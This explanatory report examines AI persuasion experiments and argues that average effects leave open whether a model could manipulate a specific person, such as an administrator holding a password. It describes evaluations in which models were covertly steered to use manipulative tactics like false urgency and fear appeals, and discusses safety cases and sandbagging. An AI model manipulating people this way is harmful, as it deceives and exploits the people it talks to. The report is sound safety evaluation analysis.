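# Average persuasion effects and targeted influence over specific people

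## What persuasion studies measure and how they are used as safety evidence

In studies of AI persuasion, people talk to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers measure whether the conversation changed the participants' beliefs or behavior. Researchers usually report the average effect across a group. AI developers now run such studies before releasing a model, and some cite the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

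Suppose a study finds that participants moved an average of four points towards the model's side on a 0–100 scale of agreement with some policy. A hospital's security officer wants to know whether the same model could talk the administrator who controls the patient database into handing over a password. Nobody in the study held such a password, and the model never asked for one, so a shift that sounds small doesn't show that the administrator would refuse. What the officer can infer from the figure depends on how the researchers produced it.

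### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. In their review of research on language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that some authors use the word only for open argument from reasons and evidence, while others also include manipulation. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense, partly because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix argument and manipulation, and because the selective use of true facts is hard to classify as either.

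Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for example by deception or pressure. A memo that gives the reasons for a new password policy is ordinary persuasion. A message that falsely warns that the reader's account will be deleted unless they confirm their password within ten minutes is manipulation. Coercion, which takes away a person's options by force, is neither persuasion nor manipulation.

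### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit participants from a paid panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online studies for small sums. Each participant reads a statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks with a model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group reads something, chats about an unrelated subject or does nothing. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers subtract the control group's average change from the treatment group's.

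Random assignment makes the subtraction meaningful. With enough people, both groups contain roughly the same mix of young and old, trusting and stubborn, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation. That difference is an estimate of the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in outcome that the treatment causes across everyone in the study. These experiments can be very large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants.

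Some researchers measure actions as well as ratings and report the share of people who acted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who talked with a persuading model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. A rise from 30% to 42.8%, for example, is 12.8 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. In the same research, effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour did not correlate, so a change in measured beliefs may not indicate how likely people are to act.

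### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) took the standard design further than most studies. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each participant made decisions in one of three domains. In public policy, they rated a proposal of national interest, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects or less certain ones.

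About a third of the participants in each domain turned over information cards slanted towards one option. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them in a set direction. For half of these people, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up ("non-explicit steering").

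The team turned the 0–100 ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. Participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or on the same side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These figures count how many people crossed a threshold and give little indication of how much anyone's rating changed. For example, a move from 49 to 51 could count as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 would not count at all.

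Participants then made two decisions that appeared to have real consequences. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other was whether to give up or risk bonus money. In the policy studies, participants could donate some of a $3 or £3 bonus (₹180 in India) to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra bonus on their chosen portfolio, and in health, they could give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

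In the finance results, among people who had first favoured the other fund, 327 of 502 (65%) switched after talking with the explicitly steered model, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) of the card readers, a gap of 30 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues express this gap as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. The odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87, after the chat and 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54, after the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The share who switched was less than twice as large after the chat as after the cards, so an odds ratio of 3.44 does not mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

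Each ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, here 2.63 to 4.51. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with the conversation having had no effect.

Odds ratios for the explicitly steered model against information cards, with 95% confidence intervals, from Akbulut and colleagues:

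| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least in health. It changed people's beliefs more readily than what they did with their money. In finance, 62% of people staked their bonus after talking with the explicitly steered model, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In policy, the corresponding donation rates were 15% and 12%, and the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference. In health, the model with non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs in 50% of participants,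 compared with 58% for the cards.

The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive by themselves. They flipped 46% of those who began on the other side, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in policy. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller. Either factor would lower the ratio, so the health result doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Because the cards in every domain favor one side, every figure in the table measures what the conversation added to slanted reading material. A control group that had read nothing relevant would have provided a lower baseline.

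The comparisons between countries also don't isolate how much more or less the model influenced people in each one, because they pool participants who read the cards with those who chatted. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, whereas more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves, in principle and with money, in both policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This could reflect a greater readiness to sign or donate, whether they had read the cards or chatted. The researchers' advice to test a model in the places where people will use it holds either way.

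The team also used a second language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate, because the automatic judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of borderline ones. Although the gap between the rates is wide, the two steering conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, possibly because the model used them when a participant was resisting. A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many people a model will persuade.

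The study by Akbulut and colleagues leaves out most of what would matter to the hospital's security officer. The researchers acknowledge that no participant could come to real harm, since inflicting it would be unethical, and that the model communicated only in text. They leave the use of highly personalised techniques on vulnerable people to future work, and they name mental health, companionship and romance as settings they did not cover. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

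### From a persuasion result to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a system in a given setting keeps risk acceptably low. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems write them too. As the paper describes it, a safety case consists of objectives, an argument that the system meets them, evidence for that argument, and the scope within which all this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

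For a weak enough model, the easiest argument to make in a safety case is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is called an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one for cyberattacks. Evaluators cannot test a model on a real power grid, so they give it "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. These exercises are a proxy evaluation, which is a test on a safer or simpler task whose result serves as evidence about the dangerous one. The developer can claim inability if the model fails the exercises and if failing them is a good sign that it would also fail against real infrastructure.

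Much depends on the second "if", and *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what it requires. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out any of those strategies. The model must still fail after developers train it specifically on the tasks, which guards against mistaking underperformance for a lack of ability.

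A developer can use a persuasion result in this kind of argument. The harm might be that a model talks an employee into giving away access. The proxy is a conversation about farm subsidies or sleeping pills with a panel member who stands to lose a few dollars. If the treatment group moves little more than the control group, or no more than it did with an earlier model, the developer takes this as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

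Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, with 610 people in the UK from the panel company Prolific. Of these, 421 were in the chat condition and 189 saw flashcards. The model was instructed to persuade and given a set of optional manipulative techniques. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for harmful manipulation, and counted this, along with similar findings for other risks, towards its decision that the model was acceptable to deploy. The company calls its work on this risk exploratory. An experiment with a few hundred people can easily miss a moderate difference between two models, so the lack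 of a significant difference is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) continues this practice, treating harmful manipulation as one of three misuse risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) offers much weaker evidence. It reports results from MakeMeSay, a game in which one language model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns. The attacker may not use the codeword itself and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, an older xAI model, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that plays such a simple game badly does not pose significant risks through advanced persuasion. The test involved no human participants. xAI was concerned with mass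 disinformation and damage to a society's ability to know what is true, and did not address whether Grok could influence a specific person.

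## What an average effect says about individuals, and what it leaves open

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on one person as the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Suppose a participant named Ana talks with a persuasive model and then rates her agreement with a policy at 60. If she had been in the control group, she would have answered 52. These two ratings are her potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which for Ana is 8 points.

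The researchers see the 60 but never the 52. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland (1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. One of his examples is a fourth grader who takes a new year-long arithmetic course. Her school learns her score at the end of the year, but it can't learn what she would have scored in the ordinary course.

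A randomised experiment avoids the problem by estimating an average effect instead of each person's effect. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over everyone in the study. Since an average of differences equals a difference of averages, this is the same as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Researchers can estimate E[Y(1)] from the treatment group and E[Y(0)] from the control group without knowing anyone's individual effect. Holland warns that if effects vary widely and only one person matters, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

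If a treatment moved everyone by the same amount, the average effect would also be the effect on each person. Smith (2022) recounts in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* that most economists assumed this until about 20 years earlier, usually without saying so. Smith explains that effects can differ because people respond differently to the same treatment, or because they receive different treatments under one name, as when caseworkers adapt a job programme to each client. Both reasons apply to a chat with a language model, which writes new messages for every participant. Some people may have moved a long way because their particular conversation went well, and a different conversation might not have moved them as far.

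### Three populations with the same average

Suppose a study of 1,000 people finds an average effect of +5 points. At least three very different populations could produce that result. In one, most people move away from the model's side.

| Population | Individual effects | Total movement | Share who moved 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All 1,000 move 5 points | 5,000 | 0% |
| Concentrated | 100 move 50 points, 900 do not move | 5,000 | 10% |
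| Split | 200 move 65 points, 800 recoil by 10 | 13,000 − 8,000 = 5,000 | 20% |

If the hospital's database administrator came from the uniform population, the model would move her slightly. If she came from the concentrated population, there would be a one in ten chance that the model could move her by half the scale. In the split population the chance would be one in five, even though the model makes most people in it more resistant.

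Researchers could sometimes distinguish these populations by looking at the full set of ratings. If everyone would have answered 40 without the conversation, the concentrated population would show up as a cluster of people at 90. But in real studies people start with a wide range of opinions, so different patterns of individual effects can produce identical data. Suppose half of the control group answers 30 and half answers 70, while half of the treatment group answers 35 and half answers 75. Everyone may have moved up by 5. Alternatively, the people who would have answered 30 may have risen to 75, a gain of 45, while those who would have answered 70 fell to 35, a loss of 35. The average effect is +5 in both cases, and recruiting more participants would not show which one occurred. A rating taken before the conversation would reveal a reversal this large, but it would not show how effects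 vary among people who start with the same rating.

Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) argue in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even under ideal conditions, an experiment usually determines only the mean effect, not the median effect or the whole distribution of effects.

### What the average rules out

If nobody moved away from the message, the average still limits how many people can have moved far toward it. Suppose 1,000 people moved 5 points on average, or 5,000 points in total. Each person who moved at least 50 points accounts for at least 50 of those points, so at most 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 people, or 10%, can have moved that far. More generally, the share of people who moved at least k points is at most the average divided by k.

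The split population exceeds this limit, with 20% of people gaining 65 points, because the 800 people who recoil offset most of the gains. A weaker limit holds if we know how far people can recoil. Suppose that nobody falls by more than r points and that a share p of people gain at least k. The average must then be at least pk − (1 − p)r, so p can't exceed (average + r) ÷ (k + r). With an average of 5, a recoil of up to 10 and a gain of 65, the limit is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%, which the split population reaches exactly.

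The smaller the average effect, the fewer people can have moved a long way. If the average is 1 point and nobody moved in the opposite direction, at most 2% of people moved 50 points or more. But the average is an estimate, so a cautious reader would use the top of its confidence interval. If the interval runs up to 3 points, the limit is 6%.

These limits are also of little use for the rarest cases. If one person in 1,000 moves the full 100 points, that adds 0.1 points to the average. If ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 25 points, a study with 5,000 people in each group will typically miss the true average by around half a point through chance alone, so it could not detect that person's contribution. A limit on the share of people who move by a given amount also doesn't identify who they are.

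### The share of people moved to act

When the outcome is an act, such as signing a petition or giving up a password, everyone belongs to one of four types. Some people would act with or without the conversation, some would not act either way, some would act only if they had the conversation, and some would act only if they did not have it.

Let p0 be the share of the control group who act and p1 the share of the treatment group. The treated people who act are those who always would plus those whom the conversation moved. The control participants who act are those who always would plus those whom the conversation would have put off. Subtracting one from the other gives:

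share moved − share put off = p1 − p0

The share put off can't be negative, so the share moved is at least p1 − p0, or zero if that is negative. The people moved act when treated and would not have acted otherwise, so their share can't exceed either p1 or 1 − p0. The share moved therefore lies between max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0).

Suppose that 10% of the control group and 15% of the treatment group act. The share moved is then somewhere between 5% and 15%, and two quite different populations mark the ends of that range:

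| Type of person | If the conversation puts nobody off | If it moves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Acts either way | 10% | 0% |
| Moved to act | 5% | 15% |
| Put off | 0% | 10% |
| Acts in neither case | 85% | 75% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives corresponding limits on the share of people whom a change harms. He starts with an online test in which two versions of a page each get clicks from half of the users who see them. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

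Kallus also considers the average effect on the worst-affected fraction of a population. The same measure can be applied to the opposite tail, the small share of people with effects far above the average. In the 10% and 15% example, the average effect is only 5 percentage points, but among the tenth of the population with the largest positive effects, the conversation moved at least half to act, and possibly all.

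Researchers can narrow the range by using what they know about participants. Suppose half of the people in the example often sign petitions and half never do. Among the frequent signers, 20% of the control group and 10% of the treatment group sign. Among the others, the figures are 0% and 20%. The overall rates are still 10% and 15%. But the conversation must have moved exactly 20% of the others to sign, since none of them would have signed without it, and between 0% and 10% of the frequent signers. The share of all participants moved to sign is therefore between 10% and 15%, at least double the average effect.

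Kallus proves that the data determine the share exactly only in special cases, such as when everyone in one of the groups behaves the same way, as with the people who never sign petitions. If no one in the control group would hand over a password unprompted, then the conversation influenced everyone in the treatment group who does. A test built around such an act avoids most of the ambiguity described in this section.

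*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls it plausible that persuasive messages put nobody off, and shows that the range shrinks to a single value if that is true. One result from Google DeepMind's manipulation study suggests otherwise. In the health domain, the information cards strengthened more people's beliefs than the model with non-explicit steering did. Taken at face value, the gap means that at least 8% of people would have become more convinced by reading the cards but not by talking with the model.

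### People who would have acted anyway

The average effect includes people who would have acted anyway, whom no message can persuade to act. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, therefore study the persuasion rate, the share who act after hearing the message among those who otherwise would not have. If the message deters nobody, this rate is (p1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0), where p1 and p0 are the shares who act with and without the message. Rises from 30% to 42.8% and from 80% to 92.8% have the same average effect, but the persuasion rate is about 18% (12.8 ÷ 70) in the first case and 64% (12.8 ÷ 20) in the second. A model with a modest average effect may therefore persuade most of the few people who still disagree.

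Jun and Lee also examine studies in which some people never receive the message. In one newspaper experiment, researchers gave households free subscriptions but could not make anyone read the paper. The fewer people read it, the less the result narrows down how persuasive it might be to those who do. The same applies to a chat study in which many participants type one-word replies and skim the answers.

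These calculations depend on random assignment. When people choose for themselves whether to hear a message, as with a televised debate, assuming that the message puts nobody off does not narrow the range of possible persuasion rates. To narrow it, researchers must also assume something about how people who choose to listen differ from those who don't, as *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) explains.

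### Limits for ratings

Fan and Park (2006), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, show how to set similar limits when the outcome is a number, such as a 0–100 rating. Suppose 60% of the control group answer 40 or less, while only 45% of the treatment group answer 50 or less. Without the conversation, 60% of the treatment group would also have answered 40 or less. Any of them whose answer rose by no more than 10 points would still be at 50 or less. Only 45% of the group are, so the answers of at least 15% must have risen by more than 10 points.

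An upper limit works in much the same way. Say that 70% of the treatment group answer 60 or less, while 20% of the control group answer 10 or less. At least 50% of people must then answer 60 or less with the treatment but above 10 without it, so they gained less than 50 points. At most half of the population can therefore have gained 50 or more.

Let F₁(y) and F₀(y) be the shares of the treatment and control groups who answer y or less. For any distance d, the share of people who moved by more than d is at least the largest value of F₀(y − d) − F₁(y), and at most 1 minus the largest value of F₁(y) − F₀(y − d), over all y on the scale. For continuous outcomes, no method can narrow these limits without more information about the participants or further assumptions. For whole-number ratings, Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, show how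 to tighten the upper limit slightly.

In practice the range is often very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applied Fan and Park's method to a field experiment with pawnshop borrowers and found that between 28% and 96% of them had a positive individual effect. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, had also found such bounds wide, and turned to assumptions about how each person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it. In the 1994 version, they obtained plausible distributions only by assuming that people who do well with the treatment are mostly the same people who would do well without it.

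### Why one participant's change is not an individual effect

Most persuasion studies collect ratings before and after the conversation, but the change in one person's rating doesn't necessarily equal the model's effect on that person. If Ben answered 20 before the chat and 70 after it, the model's effect on him could be larger or smaller than the apparent 50 points.

That reading needs two assumptions, which Holland spells out. Ben's untreated answer must not depend on when the researchers ask for it, and asking him once must not affect his next answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, which is why people feel sure that flicking it turned on the light. They are much less reasonable for an opinion. Ben may have misread the question the first time, his mood may have changed, or being asked about the policy may have led him to think about it for ten minutes.

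Choosing participants for their extreme first answers makes individual changes even harder to interpret. Imagine 1,000 untreated people whose settled opinion is 50, but who mark 30 or 70 with equal chance each time they answer. About 500 mark 30 at first. When those 500 answer again, about half mark 70, an apparent jump of 40 points, and the group's average rises from 30 to about 50. This is regression to the mean. Unusually low first answers are partly due to chance, so the same people's second answers tend to be higher on average. The problem affects any analysis restricted to people who began on the opposite side from the model, such as a count of flipped beliefs. Comparison with a control group removes this drift from the average, but not from any one participant's change.

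The control group does show how often large changes happen without persuasion. Suppose 3% of the control group and 5% of the treatment group rise by 50 points or more. If we treat such a rise as a yes-or-no outcome, the earlier limits apply, and the conversation pushed between 2% and 5% of people over that threshold. Even these people need not have individual effects of 50 points, because someone who would have risen by 45 anyway needed only another 5.

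### Comparing quantiles and variances

Another approach compares people at the same rank in each group. The 90th percentile is the rating that 90% of a group are at or below. Suppose it is 80 in the control group and 95 in the treatment group. The people near the top of the treatment group may not be the ones who would have been near the top without treatment, so the 15-point difference does not imply that the conversation moved the most enthusiastic people by 15 points, or that the 90th percentile of individual effects is 15.

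In the earlier example, with ratings of 30 and 70 in one group and 35 and 75 in the other, the gap between groups is 5 points at every rank, but half of the people may have gained 45 points. Fan and Park show that such gaps match the quantiles of individual effects only if the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged and the gaps grow steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top.

Comparing the gaps at different ranks can still disprove the idea that everyone moved by the same amount, because a constant effect would produce the same gap at every rank, apart from chance. Smith describes how Heckman and colleagues tested this with data on women in a large US job training programme. They calculated the gap at each percentile and then the variance of those gaps. To see how much variance chance alone would produce, they also compared pairs of random samples from the control group. The actual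 variance was clearly larger, so the programme did not affect all the women equally.

A simpler test is to compare the spread of ratings in the two groups. If everyone moves by the same amount, the standard deviation stays the same. If the groups' standard deviations differ by more than chance would explain, the effect on the rating must vary from person to person. Some of that variation can come from the scale itself, since a person who would have answered 98 can't gain 5 points on a scale that ends at 100.

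The treated and control groups can have the same spread even if individual effects vary widely. In the 30-and-70 example, both groups have a standard deviation of 20, whether everyone gained 5 points or half gained 45 and half lost 35. The standard deviation of individual effects lies between the difference of the two groups' standard deviations and their sum, which here means between 0 and 40. Smith recommends that experimenters always report a lower limit on how much effects vary, and notes that the upper limit is usually too large to be useful.

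Even if we knew exactly how widely individual effects vary, we still wouldn't know whether a few people moved much further than the rest. Suppose the average effect is 5 points and the standard deviation of individual effects is 6. Half of the people could have moved 11 points and the other half 1 point in the opposite direction. Or one person in 100 could have moved about 65 points and everyone else about 4.4. Only in the second case can the model move anyone most of the way across the scale.

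### Testing for large individual effects

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, developed a test for the largest individual effects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the conversation moved anyone by more than 10 points. She first assumes that it moved everyone by exactly 10, and subtracts 10 from each treated person's rating to get what that person would have answered without treatment. If the assumption is right, the adjusted ratings don't depend on who was in which group. A computer then shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the treatment group's adjusted ratings come out at least as far ahead as they did with the real labels. She rejects the assumption if this almost never happens.

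Statisticians had long criticised tests of the hypothesis that a treatment has the same effect on everybody, because hardly anyone believes it does. Caughey and colleagues proved that, for many common ways of comparing the groups, a test that rejects a uniform effect of 10 points as too small also rules out every pattern in which nobody moved by more than 10 points, so at least one participant must have moved further. Repeating the test with different numbers gives a lower confidence limit for the largest individual effect. An extension gives limits for the second largest, the third largest and so on, and for how many participants moved by more than a given amount.

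A study of benzene, an industrial chemical, compared chromosome damage in 20 exposed people and 20 similar unexposed people. Applying the method to this study gives 90% confidence that benzene would harm at least 15 of the 40, and at least 9 of them by 5 points or more on the study's measure. The largest individual effect was at least 14.2.

When only a few people respond strongly, a difference between group averages dilutes their responses among everyone else's. Caughey and colleagues often had more success with a statistic that counts how often a treated person has the highest outcome across all possible small sets of participants. Larger sets give more weight to the few people with very high outcomes.

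Each interval from this method starts at a lower limit and runs to infinity. An evaluator can therefore use it to show that a model moved some participants a long way, but a developer can't use it to rule this out. Reversing the signs helps only a little. It might show, for example, that at least 900 of 1,000 participants moved less than 20 points, but it would set no limit on how far the other 100 moved.

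## How much people differ in their response to AI persuasion

An average effect only loosely limits what the individual effects can be, so measuring how much people differ requires experiments designed for that purpose. Few such experiments exist, and much of the variation researchers have reported in AI persuasion is not variation between people.

Suppose AI messages move participants by an average of 3 points in one study and 10 in another. The second group may have been easier to persuade, or the second study may have used an issue on which few people had firm views, an election with less familiar candidates, or a better model. Effect heterogeneity means that effects vary from person to person. Average effects can differ between issues, elections, or models without it. For example, everyone might move 3 points on immigration and 10 points on farm subsidies.

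A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, usually measures how much those results differ. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no difference in persuasiveness on average, though newer models have made that result out of date. Their I² was 76%, meaning that about three-quarters of the variation among the 12 results was beyond what chance would produce. I² doesn't measure how much the people within any one study differed. It is also unclear why the results varied. The model, the topic and the format (a chat or a single message) each explained little when tested separately. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but that analysis fitted six numbers to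 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise.

Variation between people matters to the hospital's security officer because the administrator may be unusually easy to persuade. Variation between topics and between models also matters, because an attacker can choose both.

### The case for near-uniform effects

The strongest evidence that people respond alike comes from political advertising. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some participants current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

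The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The change in vote intentions could be due to chance. Coppock and colleagues mostly did not find the large effects in particular groups that many political scientists had suspected were hidden by small averages like these. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in closely contested states and people elsewhere. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The main exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, while Republicans showed no matching preference.

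They also suggested why earlier research had found so many differences. Four of their 59 estimates for candidate ratings stood out from the rest, one of them at almost half a point in the wrong direction. If journals had published only those four, other researchers might have developed theories about what made those advertisements special, even though chance could explain the results.

If AI persuasion works the same way, a small average means a small effect on nearly everyone, and the security officer could infer a good deal about the administrator from the average. That is a serious hypothesis, but the advertising experiments support it less directly than they seem to. After allowing for chance, Coppock and colleagues estimated that the effects on vote intention had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, both across experiments and across groups defined by party and state. Most group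 effects would then lie between about −3 and +5 points. Each of those effects is an average over many people, so the measurements don't establish the conclusion that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person". The researchers do not claim that effects are the same for everyone, and they did not measure personality, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking things through.

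There is also reason to expect a chatbot's effects to vary more from person to person than an advertisement's. A language model gives each participant a different conversation, whereas everyone assigned to an advertisement saw the same video, about candidates they had been hearing about for months.

### AI against expert persuaders

Conversations with current models also have much larger average effects than those advertisements had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was a person or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and they weren't told which. A control group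 chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and hired roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The third experiment used professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

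Effects in points on a 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals, from Hackenburg and colleagues:

| Human persuaders | Their effect against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3–6.1) | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 (5.8–8.7) | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8–9.7) | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 (7.7–11.8) | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |
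| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 (5.4–8.5) | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

The AI's effect compared with control, averaged over the first two experiments, was 13.9 points. With that average, up to 28% of people could have moved 50 points or more toward the AI's side (13.9 ÷ 50), even if nobody moved away from it.

The persuaders differed surprisingly little. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average, and the highest was 9.9 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' message length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better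 than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. Most of the 14.7-pence difference between the AI and the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and this figure is more relevant to a threat that depends on whether one person acts.

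The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4–3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The AI average is again consistent with everyone keeping about a seventh of the original shift, or with a seventh of the people keeping all of it. This difference would not matter to an attacker who needs a password the same day.

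#### What the subgroup results compare

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants into 49 groups based on 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of the groups, and the lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much the AI's own effect varies between groups. For example, if the AI moved younger people by 20 points and older people by 8, while human persuaders moved them by 14 and 2, the AI's lead would be 6 points in both groups, even though its effect on younger people would be two and a half times as large.

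Two characteristics clearly changed the size of the lead. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 among those at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different kinds of human persuader. Some opponents would have crossed the midpoint even after a chat about an unrelated topic such as gardening, so the 48% is not necessarily the share whom the AI converted. If 15% of opponents in the control group crossed over, for instance, the AI would have converted between 33% and 48%. The gap between the AI and human persuaders was 16.5 percentage points, so at least about one opponent in six would have switched after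 talking with the AI but not after talking with a person.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

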